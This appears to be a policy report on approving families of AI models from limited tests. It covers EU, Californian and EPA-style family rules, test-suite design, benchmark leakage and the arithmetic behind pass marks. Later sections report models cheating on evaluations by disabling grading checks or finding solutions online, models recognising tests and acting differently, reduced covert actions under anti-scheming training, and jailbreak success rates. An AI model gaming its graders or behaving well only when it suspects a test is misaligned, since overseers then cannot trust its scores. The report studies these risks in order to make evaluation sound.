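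*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) makes the best case for testing one member of a family. Al Hasan and Biswas gave 21 openly available models four sets of harmless, borderline and hateful prompts and found that how often models refused or complied varied less within families than between them. From Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, for example, the rate of unsafe answers on a hate-speech test stayed below 0.12%. They conclude that one version appears "reasonably representative" of the models that share its approach to safety training. However, the study covers few generations per family, and its differences between families are not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07 for unnecessary refusals and 0.14 for harmful answers). A test that almost every member passes also cannot reveal much difference between them. In Pal's study, the three Qwen models were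 ten points apart on plain requests and 58 points apart when jailbreaks made the test harder.

### Results for copies and imitations

Compression (quantisation) stores each weight with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. Because the copy derives from the original and is nearly as capable, it is the family member that officials may be most tempted to leave untested. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that compression to three bits per weight produced bias on 6–21% of test items where the original model had shown none. Standard quality measures did not detect the change. Milder compression does less harm and can help. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which compressed models sometimes refused more than the originals, and in which some four-bit copies were at least as trustworthy as their originals. Officials therefore cannot estimate a compressed copy's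 score by subtracting a few points from the original's, because compression could raise or lower it.

Fine-tuning is harder to predict because its effect depends on the base model. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several fine-tuning methods that train only a small part of a model, using four base models. Some combinations preserved safety, some worsened it and some improved it. Gemma got worse in all eleven categories of harm, and Llama held up best. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned models made from two base models. Models with the same starting point, data and settings got different harmfulness scores when trained with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training. Two agencies that fine-tune the same model in the same way could therefore get one version that passes and one that fails.

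Safety is also harder to measure after fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety prompts with incoherent text, which automated judges score unreliably. The choice of benchmark or judge could change the conclusion about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe.

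DeepSeek made small versions of its R1 model by training other companies' open models to imitate it, a method called distillation. Al Hasan and Biswas found that the version with 7 billion weights gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the harmful prompts in one benchmark. DeepSeek built it on a mathematics version of Qwen2.5, and the ordinary Qwen2.5 chat model of the same size gave unsafe answers to 0.16%. The comparison is imperfect because the two did not start from exactly the same model, but the gap is too large for an official to assume that Qwen's good record carried over. Neither the DeepSeek name nor the Qwen ancestry is enough to decide which family such a model belongs to. An official also can't assume that distilled models of different sizes are equally safe. Pal cites a study of DeepSeek's distilled models in which an automated attack succeeded about 33% of the time at 1.5 billion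 weights and 55% at 32 billion.

### Three legal tests

Lawmakers have already had to decide when one model is close enough to another to share its paperwork. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary route for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a family rule. Its safety chapter lets a developer lean on the assessment of an earlier "safe reference model" when a new one is "similarly safe or safer". To serve as a reference, a model must normally have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the developer must know its design and safeguards well. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

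1. The developer does not "reasonably foresee any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
2. Its scores on light benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
3. There are "no known differences" in matters such as architecture, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would foreseeably cause a material increase in risk.

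The developer must add a safety margin for uncertainty and compare the model with its reference separately for each risk, so a model could be similar enough for biological weapons but not for cyberattacks. According to the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a similarly safe model can be exempt from independent outside evaluation. Its developer also doesn't have to publish certain summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

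These conditions are stricter than a shared name, but they have two gaps. First, a model that was on the market before the Code's publication can serve as a reference without a full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Second, the benchmark condition checks for higher ability, while the main danger in a smaller model may be weaker resistance to attack. A small Qwen model would easily meet this condition when compared with a larger one, because it is less capable. Only the third condition could exclude it, but that condition covers known differences, and a developer that has never tried to jailbreak the small model may not know of any.

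The Code usually defines "model" broadly, to include versions with different fine-tuning, tools or safeguards, but in these comparisons the word means "a single model version". A claim that two models are similar therefore needs to identify the exact version of each. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, proposed that every report to the EU's AI Office include a standard summary stating which version was tested and what access the testers had.

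Under a European Commission guideline, outsiders who modify another developer's model take on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses "more than one-third of the original model's training compute", meaning computing power (*General FAQ*). The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that an outsider should become a provider only after a "significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", which the Commission expects from modifications above that threshold. If the original developer continues to work on its own model, the Commission treats everything after the start of the main pretraining run as the same model.

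A modification that uses less than one-third of the original training compute can still change a model considerably. Light fine-tuning uses far less than that, and it made Gemma worse in all eleven categories. The Commission wrote the guideline to assign legal duties. An agency that used it to decide which test results still apply would accept the original model's results for nearly every fine-tuned copy.

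California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report before or when it releases "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer, but does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they decide when a model has changed enough. Two companies could therefore use different criteria and both comply. The law requires disclosure, including summaries of risk assessments, but sets no test that a modified version must pass.

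### How US rules certify an engine family

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long approved groups of engines based on test results from one or two of them. *Selecting engine families*, in the eCFR (the continuously updated online version of US federal regulations), requires manufacturers of heavy-duty engines to divide their products into families "expected to have similar characteristics for criteria emissions throughout the useful life". Criteria emissions are common pollutants such as nitrogen oxides and soot. Engines are therefore grouped by the emissions that the test measures, regardless of brand.

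The rule then lists the features that must match:

- fuel and combustion cycle;
- cooling system;
- air intake;
- catalytic converters and other exhaust treatment;
- cylinder layout and spacing;
- method of engine control;
- the numerical emission limits that apply.

A family lasts for a single model year. A manufacturer may split a group if it shows that the members will pollute differently. It may combine mismatched engines only in unusual circumstances, and it must show that their emissions will be similar. To merge groups under eCFR's *Test group determination*, car makers need "substantial evidence" of similar emissions and must hold every vehicle to the strictest limit that applies to any of them. They must also show that the merged group would still produce enough data from cars on the road and leave responsibility for recalls clear.

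eCFR's *Testing requirements for certification* requires the manufacturer to test the engine that injects the most fuel per cylinder per combustion cycle at maximum torque, unless engineering judgement suggests another is more likely to exceed a limit. This keeps the manufacturer from choosing its cleanest engine. The EPA can repeat the test, and its results then become the official ones. Before testing, the agency may set any adjustable part anywhere in that part's practical range, so a manufacturer cannot pass by relying on one favourable setting.

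The engine that emits the most of one pollutant may not emit the most of another. Cars emit fuel vapour from the tank as well as exhaust from the engine, and eCFR's *Emission data vehicle selection* lets regulators and manufacturers group cars separately for each. Two cars in different exhaust groups can share one fuel vapour test. For cold-weather tests under one set of standards, the manufacturer picks the car it expects to emit the most carbon monoxide at 20 degrees Fahrenheit, and may have to test a second car for hydrocarbons.

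The rules also account for wear. A carmaker estimates ageing from the configuration it expects to deteriorate most, according to Counsel Stack's *Durability data vehicle selection*. Under the eCFR rules for small off-road engines, the manufacturer multiplies the test result by a deterioration factor for wear over the engine's full life. If a new engine emits 80% of the limit and the factor is 1.3, the official figure is 104% of the limit and the engine fails. If tests suggest that an engine gets cleaner with age, the manufacturer must use a factor of one, so it gets no credit for the improvement.

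### What an AI family lacks

Testing one engine works because there is a physical reason to expect more pollution from the engine that burns more fuel in each cycle. If that engine passes, officials have good grounds to expect the others to pass too. No comparable quantity exists for language models, so an official who picks one as the worst case is usually guessing. Pal found that the small models were weakest, *JailBound* found the weakest Gemma in the middle of its range, and attack success on DeepSeek's imitations rose with size.

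Unlike engines, AI models also face attackers, who look for whichever jailbreak works on a particular model. Chang and colleagues found that the best jailbreak usually changes between models from separate pretraining runs. A model can withstand every attack that defeated its sibling and still fail against one that the laboratory did not try. This weakens the case for treating one member as the worst case, even when a fixed set of attacks identifies one.

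AI models have no close equivalent to engine wear. Frozen weights do not age, and the changes that matter come from new attacks and provider updates. No smooth factor describes these changes, so specific events need to trigger re-testing. The EPA can also test engines under different driving conditions to look for defeat devices, which reduce pollution control in normal driving. An AI model that recognizes tests and behaves differently during them poses a similar problem, except that there may be no separate part for an inspector to find.

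Officials can copy other parts of the engine rules without knowing any physics. One provision bars manufacturers of heavy-duty engines from leaving the tested engine's control hardware off untested versions. The AI equivalent would require every model in a family to have the same filters, refusal training and access limits as the tested model, so that a version with fewer safeguards could not be covered by that model's result. An AI regulator could also put the burden of proof on a developer that wants a wider family, and test at any setting available to customers.

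Measurement can partly replace the missing physical reason. A laboratory could run a short screening test on every member and give the full suite to whichever does worst. Pal's results offer some support for this, because plain requests ranked the twelve models almost exactly as the jailbreaks did, and in the same order within the Qwen and Llama lines. Screening with plain requests would have found the weakest member of each line but badly understated its weakness. The smallest Qwen model failed 11.8% of the time on plain requests and 70.8% with jailbreaks. Attackers who tailor their methods to each model might also produce a different order.

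### One family, five members

Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It pretrains a small model separately on the same data, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and then teaches it to imitate the large model's answers. It also sells a four-bit compressed copy of the large model. A benefits agency fine-tunes the large model on its own case letters with 10²² operations and gives the result a new name. Finally, the developer offers a version of the large model only to vetted security teams, with the same weights but without the cybersecurity and biology filters.

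The table shows whether each boundary puts the other four products in the same family as the large model.

| Boundary | Small model | Compressed copy | Agency copy | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand name | In | In | Out | In |
| Base weights | Out | In | In | In |
| Training data and method | In for data, out for method | In | Out | In |
| Computing power | Out | In | In | In |
| Measured ability | Out | In | In on general tests | In |
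| Similarly safe or safer (EU code) | Depends on its resistance to attack | Depends on the effect of compression | Does not apply: the agency is not a provider | Out for cyber and biological risks |
| One-third guideline (EU) | Does not apply: a separate pretraining run | Same model | In | Same model |
| SB 53 (California) | Below the 10²⁶ threshold | Developer decides | Probably no report, if only agency staff use it | Developer decides |

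All five simple boundaries include the restricted version, which has the fewest safeguards. Only the EU code's comparison clearly excludes it. The agency copy is well within the one-third guideline, because a third of the original computing power is 10²⁶ operations and the agency used a ten-thousandth of that.

No single boundary suits every risk, so the car rules offer a better pattern, with a separate group for each thing that officials measure. Models that share weights can sensibly be grouped when the test is for dangerous knowledge. When the test is for resistance to jailbreaks, their safeguards must also match, so the restricted version belongs in a separate group from the rest. The small model would need its own tests or evidence that it behaves like the large one.

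The members to test in full would then be as follows.

| Risk | Members to test in full | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Restricted version | It has the family's full ability and the least filtering, so it shows what a user could get by defeating the large model's filters |
| Jailbreaks | The worst in a short screening of the other four members, and the agency copy | Nobody can predict the weakest member from its size, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals |
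| Biased decisions | Compressed copy and agency copy | Compression and fine-tuning can change individual answers without changing the average |
| Factual errors | Small model and agency copy | The small model probably knows least, and the agency copy answers specialised questions |
| Needless refusals | Large model and agency copy | The large model has all the filters, and fine-tuning can move refusals either way |

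The small compressed model still needs a light benchmark for dangerous knowledge, to confirm that it scores no higher than the restricted version. The EU code's broad definition of "model" supports this choice of family members, because it directs assessors to count the most advanced versions, including those with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use. If the compressed model became the most widely used version, that alone would be a reason to test it more fully.

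Testing all five members on all five risks would take 25 full runs. This plan takes at most nine, plus the screening. Four of the nine are for the agency copy, so the agency can reuse only the result on weapons and cyberattacks, and only if the case letters have nothing to do with either subject. A copy that needs this much testing of its own is better treated as a separate model, with the agency responsible for the results.

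## Building and running a fixed test suite

Once officials know which models in a family to test, they need a fixed test suite, and they have to make most of the choices about it before testing begins.

Two public documents cover much of this work. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2, January 2026) deals with tests in which software puts questions to a model and grades the answers without a person judging each one. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and says such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, builds on NIST's draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) and adds detail for outside testers.

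Both pieces of guidance mainly cover tests of ability. The International Network's guidance leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, measurements of how a model tends to behave, and tests of agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. Of GSA's three entry tests for USAi, only question answering clearly falls within this guidance, so officials have less help with the tests for safety and resistance to attack.

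### Stating the claim

Officials should start by writing down the claim that a pass will support. It should specify the model version, its set-up, the behaviour being tested, the range of requests and a limit. "The model is safe" is too vague for any test result to settle. A usable claim might be that a named version, with its standard filters on, gives real help with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests on a defined list, including when users wrap them in published jailbreaks. A pass on that claim would not cover jailbreaks that nobody has published yet.

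The International Network asks testers to define what they are measuring, state what they have left out, and measure different skills separately. For example, a test that asks a model about disability benefits in Spanish measures both its knowledge of the rules and its command of Spanish. If the model scores 70%, the agency can't tell from that score which is weak, but it could find out by also asking the same questions in English.

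For a family approval, the claim also has to name the untested members and explain why they should give similar results. This makes it harder for an agency to assume later that the approval covers a version nobody considered.

### Choosing the items

The International Network recommends that testers survey existing benchmarks and read the items by hand. They should check that the difficulty is right and that the items vary enough to stop one quirk of wording from distorting the score. They also need a comparison, such as the score of human experts, because 10% could be poor on one test and remarkable on another.

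A large benchmark can still be narrow. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 items, and in each one a model must repair a real fault in a piece of software. All the items come from 12 projects written in Python, according to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the test on new models. A high score is good evidence that a model can fix bugs in well-known Python projects, but much weaker evidence that it can fix bugs in the decades-old systems that many agencies run.

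Test items for a model family also have to be hard enough to separate its members. Jailbreaks separated the Qwen models far better than plain requests did.

Automation can also bias the choice of tests. The International Network warns that testers may come to favour tasks that a computer can mark. Software can check more easily whether a letter to a claimant gives the right deadline than whether the claimant would understand it. An approval based only on deadline checks would not show that claimants can understand the letters.

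### Public or secret items

Public test items let vendors see what officials expect and let outsiders find mistakes. But public items also tend to end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory instead of skill. Secret items, such as the DualChem questions, avoid this problem as long as they stay secret.

In July 2026 NIST opened the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests AI models on secret data. Its road map (NIST, 2026) describes two kinds of participant. Data providers supply a task and a dataset that other participants cannot see. Model providers submit their models, and NIST runs them on the data in a closed-off environment. NIST then publishes the scores of each model by name, with measures of uncertainty. A hospital group, for example, could learn how well leading models read its scans without giving those scans to a company that might train on them.

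AITE is still small. It opened with three tests and results from one model. Bennet (2026) reported in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* that all three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually, some on sensitive government data.

The AITE programme doesn't grant approvals, but an agency could use its scores as evidence for one. Entry is voluntary, so a developer can submit its best model and leave out its small ones. The road map mentions no pass mark, and NIST says that naming a product does not imply endorsement.

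### Setting the instructions and sampling

Small differences in how testers ask a question can change a model's answer, so the suite has to specify the system prompt, the wording and format of each question, and the sampling settings. One of these settings, temperature, controls how often the model picks a less likely next word. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary slightly, partly because the provider's computers process requests in batches. Testers also choose the reasoning effort, which is how much the model works through a problem before answering. More effort generally improves the answers and raises the cost.

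According to the International Network, the same model can have materially different abilities depending on which provider hosts it, for example because one provider has compressed the weights or accepts only shorter documents. If a laboratory tests a model on the developer's own service, the results may not hold for the copy that an agency rents from a cloud company.

Testers often improve their prompts as they work. If they do this on the items used for the final score, the score rises for reasons that won't carry over to new questions. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's abilities. As a starting point, it suggests using a handful of items to explore, 70–80% to refine the prompts, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. In a suite of 600 items, 120 to 180 would then count toward that score. A government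 laboratory could keep more of its secret items for scoring by refining its prompts on similar public ones.

### Opposite set-ups for danger and behaviour

Officials testing for dangerous abilities want to know the most that a determined person could get out of a model. They should therefore remove the filters and refusals, tailor the prompts to each model and allow many attempts. With the safeguards on, a model might refuse every question about nerve agents and score zero, even though it could answer them without the safeguards. Anyone who defeated the safeguards would then have access to an ability that the official record shows as absent. CAISI tests some models this way. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

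A test of good behaviour should show the behaviour users will encounter, so testers keep the safeguards on and match the product's settings. Testers who rewrote the prompts until the model behaved well would mostly be measuring their own skill, and those who switched the filters off might fail a product for answers its users would seldom see.

| Choice | Test of dangerous ability | Test of good behaviour |
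|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off or reduced | On, as users get them |
| Prompts | Tailored to each model until it does its best | The same for every model, and close to real use |
| Several tries at one item | One success is enough to count | The average, or the worst result |
| A refusal | Hides the ability, so testers try again | Counts as a result: good for a harmful request, bad for a harmless one |
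| Likely cause of a false pass | Testers did not try hard enough | The test did not resemble real use |

Jailbreak tests need a mixture of the two. The safeguards stay on, because officials are testing them, but the testers push as hard as an attacker would. A suite that covers all three purposes needs three protocols and should report three results, because an average would have no clear meaning.

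Even a well-run test of dangerous ability can't show how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Measuring that takes an uplift study, which compares people who use AI with people who have only, for instance, internet search. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence, NIST announced a draft on such studies on 24 November, with comments open until 22 February.

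### Scoring the answers

When an item has one right answer, software can compare the model's reply with an answer key. For free text, testers usually have another language model grade the reply against a written rubric. The International Network advises them to check these automated judges against human graders on a representative sample. For a model family, the sample should include answers from every kind of model in it, especially fine-tuned models, whose answers the judges can misgrade.

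Testers also have to decide how to combine several tries at the same item. Suppose a model gives a particular answer on one try in five, independently each time, and the testers try five times:

- If one success is enough, the item counts 1 − 0.8⁵ of the time, or about 67%.
- If they average the tries, the expected score is 20%.
- If the model must succeed every time, the item counts 0.2⁵ of the time, or about 0.03%.

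When a test asks a model the same question several times, the way to score the answers depends on what is being tested. If the test looks for dangerous answers, a single one should count as a failure, because an attacker can ask again. If it looks for correct tax advice, the average score estimates the share of taxpayers who would receive it, while requiring every answer to be correct identifies the questions an agency can safely leave to the model.

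Some models also get high scores without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI searched the centre's old test records for cheating and found that some models had looked up solutions online and others had disabled the checks meant to grade them. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of the records of one internal cybersecurity test, and in well under 1% for two public benchmarks. Reading every record by hand takes too long, and spot checks can miss rare behaviour, so CAISI suggests using AI tools to help search them.

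### Setting the pass mark

NIST's programmes produce measurements for others to judge. One programme, ARIA, adds red-teaming and field tests to ordinary model tests. Its evaluation plan states that the programme is not for certification, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. An agency that wants to approve models has to choose its own pass marks.

Officials should set the pass mark before anyone sees a score. The International Network considers it best practice to preregister experiments, which means agreeing on them in writing before starting. If officials choose the mark after seeing the results, they can place it just below a favoured vendor's score or just above an unpopular vendor's, and if they do neither, they can't prove that afterwards.

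The right pass mark depends on whether a person checks the model's work. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable where a person reviews its work but inadequate where it acts alone. A model that drafts replies for a caseworker to review can therefore have a lower pass mark than one that sends replies itself.

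Each risk needs its own pass mark, since otherwise good grammar could offset biased decisions. Severe failures need a separate count, because an average gives a badly formatted table and an unauthorised payment equal weight. A result close to the pass mark may fall on the wrong side by chance, and testers express this uncertainty with a confidence interval.

### Recording the run

The records should allow another laboratory to repeat the test. The International Network recommends recording the model version, provider, exact test code, prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules, and keeping full logs of the model's answers and the judge's decisions. Testers should compare an early sample of results with the developer's published scores, because a large gap may mean that the host is running a degraded copy.

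Epoch AI publishes this kind of record for SWE-bench Verified, including the tools it gives each model, the limits on input and output, and a history of changes. In February 2026 it upgraded the software around the test and the limits. It says this improved scores significantly, although the models and questions were the same. Epoch re-tested key models, and its main chart now shows only results from the new set-up by default. If a government suite changed this way, a model that failed in January might pass in March with no change to its weights. An approval should therefore name both the suite version and the model version.

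The number of items can vary too. Epoch leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its computers. Developers have reported scores on 477, 489 and 500 problems. Epoch calculates that leaving out its 16 could change a score by at most 3.2 points and probably changes it by far less. Even a small change could matter to a vendor just under a pass mark.

### The case for one suite

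With a fixed suite, officials can compare a model with its siblings, its predecessor and its rivals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* makes this case for defence purchasing, arguing that the Pentagon lacks standard safety benchmarks and so risks buying models that underperform or behave unpredictably. It proposes common safety thresholds, a shared store of benchmarks, and repeated testing throughout a model's life.

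Testing every vendor's models on the same suite also treats vendors equally. If the pass mark were published, a vendor such as xAI would know what to fix before GSA tested its model again.

The most practical argument for a fixed test suite is the cost of good items. To make SWE-bench Verified, software engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three people on each, and kept 500. That is about ten reviews for each problem kept. The cost is affordable when spread over dozens of models, but few agencies could pay it separately for each product they consider.

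NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for building an assessment around one organisation's aims, on the grounds that uses of AI vary too much for a single approach. The defence memo also recommends tests for particular uses over broad commercial ones. A fixed suite and tailored tests can be combined if a central laboratory runs a common core and each agency adds items from its own work. Only the common core can support a decision about a whole family, because the agencies' items will differ.

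### Leaked items and wrong answer keys

OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, both of which apply to any suite that officials build from public material.

The first weakness is leakage, where test problems end up in a model's training data. OpenAI used one model to test whether three others, made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce material from the test. For at least some problems, all three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem's wording. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The grading tests for one of them required a setting that the problem never clearly asked for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the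 setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training.

The other reason is faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. Some grading tests rejected correct repairs, for example by requiring a function name that the problem never mentioned. Others checked for unrequested features.

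That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole test, even if all the unaudited problems were sound. Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% were flawed. A skilled model with no memory of the answers could score no higher than about 84% if it failed every flawed problem. The best published score had already reached 80.9%. A regulator who set the pass mark at 90% would mostly have rewarded models for remembering the answers.

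Tests written by experts can also contain wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard academic test, and found that 16 had official answers that were incorrect or physically impossible.

Leakage can also distort comparisons within a family. Newer members are usually trained on more recent text, which is more likely to include a public test and discussions of it, so they may score higher than older members without being any better at the work. A small model trained to imitate a larger one might pick up some of the test answers the larger one learned.

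### Tests that nearly every model passes

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by Epoch AI. When its hardest level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version in September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate the best models. Tier 4 reached that point in 14 months, so a test suite could become saturated before a two-year approval expired.

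Saturation does little harm when the pass mark only sets a minimum level of competence, because a reading test that every good model passes still catches a bad one. It causes more trouble in a test of dangerous ability, where officials hope for low scores. When every new model scores near the top, the test can no longer show that any of them is harmless. Officials then need harder items, or an uplift study, to distinguish a model that can answer textbook questions from one that could guide a novice through the work.

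### High scores on a single try

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy and that some AI model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when the researchers counted a question only if the model was right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants.

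Officials can use the size of this drop to judge how a model fails. A model that always gets the same 3% of questions wrong would still score 97% if it had to answer correctly on every try. If its mistakes were random, it would get all five tries right on only about 86% of the questions (0.97⁵). The researchers used a different procedure, so the match with their figure is a coincidence, but the arithmetic shows how a model that scores 97% can be unreliable on many questions.

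An agency can manage the first kind of model by keeping difficult questions away from it, but it can't do that with the second because it can't tell in advance which answers will be wrong. Princeton University researchers found both patterns when they tested 14 leading models in more than 500 runs, giving each task five times. They also found that rewording a request without changing its meaning could make an agent fail. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call their findings preliminary and note that they used a limited set of benchmarks. Still, a newer family member with a higher score may not be more dependable.

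### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product that behaved differently under test. The company sold them in the United States from 2009 to 2015, and they met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. Their software detected tests from clues such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's September 2015 notice of violation, which covered about 482,000 cars.

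The official emissions test was fixed and public, so Volkswagen's software only had to recognise one laboratory routine. The first strong evidence of cheating came from researchers at West Virginia University, who put measuring equipment into cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the nitrogen oxide limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. Volkswagen admitted using the software more than a year later, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 cars.

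A language model can recognize tests without anyone writing software to detect them. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of AI tests, and test questions often look artificial. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Models were better at spotting tests of agents than tests of ordinary chat.

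There is evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. The researchers found that this suspicion itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

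Counts of how often a model says it suspects a test, like Anthropic's for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, understate the problem, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The International Network describes this unstated recognition as an open research question and asks testers to report stated suspicions alongside their scores.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test items, it will misbehave in only 1% of them. It would pass a 2% limit despite misbehaving at more than twice that rate in real use. Comparing models in a family would not easily reveal the problem either. If the largest model were the best at recognising tests, it might appear to behave better than the others for that reason alone.

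### Choosing among the remedies

Keeping questions secret is the best defence against leakage, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, and it makes wrong official answers harder to find. Outsiders discovered the flawed physics questions because they could read them. A vendor that fails a secret test can't check whether the official answer was right, so a fair scheme needs a way to appeal and independent experts who can see the questions. Secret questions also reach a company's computers whenever a laboratory tests a model through that company's service. Testing in a closed environment, as AITE does, reduces the risk of a leak, but developers may be unwilling to hand over their most valuable models.

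Replacing some items regularly limits the damage from leaks and lets officials raise the difficulty as models improve. It also means that a model tested in March and one tested in September no longer take the same test. Exam boards handle this by repeating a few questions from one version to the next and using them to compare difficulty. An AI testing laboratory could do the same and also watch the repeated items for leaks. If models start doing much better on the old questions than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones have probably leaked. Officials can publish items once they are retired, so that outsiders can look for errors.

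Repeated tries are the easiest remedy to adopt because they need no new questions, but they cost more. A plan with nine full test runs grows to 45 if the laboratory tries every item five times. The laboratory could save money by repeating only a sample of items, or only those where a wrong answer would do serious harm. Repetition can't expose a model that recognises the test every time.

Unannounced tests come closest to the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. A laboratory testing AI models could use an ordinary customer account, so that the developer couldn't give it special treatment. The model could still recognize a test from its text, so the items have to look like real work, such as requests from an agency's own staff with the personal details removed. Tests of dangerous abilities can't be unannounced, because the testers usually need the developer to switch off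 the safeguards.

A laboratory could send a few hundred realistic requests unannounced through an ordinary account, rather than its whole suite, and compare their failure rate with that of similar items in the formal test. If a model fails 1% of the time in the formal test and 4% through the ordinary account, officials should not rely on the formal score until they know why.

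## Calculating what a pass shows

A test run is a sample of a model's behaviour. An official wants to know the true failure rate, the share of all similar requests on which the model would fail, but a test can only narrow the range in which that rate lies. The International Network's guidance on testing does not cover how to interpret results, so the calculations have to come from another source.

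### No failures

Suppose a model answers 1,000 items and fails none. Suppose also that the laboratory picked the items at random from the kind of request the approval covers, and that the items are independent, so failing one makes failing another no more likely. The true failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass all 1,000 items about nine times out of ten.

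A model with failure rate p passes one item with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of passing all 1,000 is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so a clean run would be no surprise. At 0.3% the chance falls to 5%. By convention, statisticians set aside any rate that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time, which makes 0.3% the 95% upper bound. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the general formula:

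upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Dividing 3 by the number of items gives nearly the same answer, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. An agency that sends this model a million similar requests could see as many as 3,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, but the test cannot show that.

The same formula gives the number of clean items that an official must ask for to support a given limit.

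| Limit on the failure rate | Items needed, with no failures | Failures the limit allows in a million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |

*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing AI systems, requires the trials behind such counts to be independent and to come from the conditions in which the system will operate.

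Levy and Perl (2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that a regulator should fix the acceptable failure probability, and the range of inputs it applies to, before anyone tests. They find that no major AI framework includes such a figure. In aviation, a critical function such as flight control may fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. By the rule of three, supporting that figure through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Aviation's software standard also requires a traceable development process.

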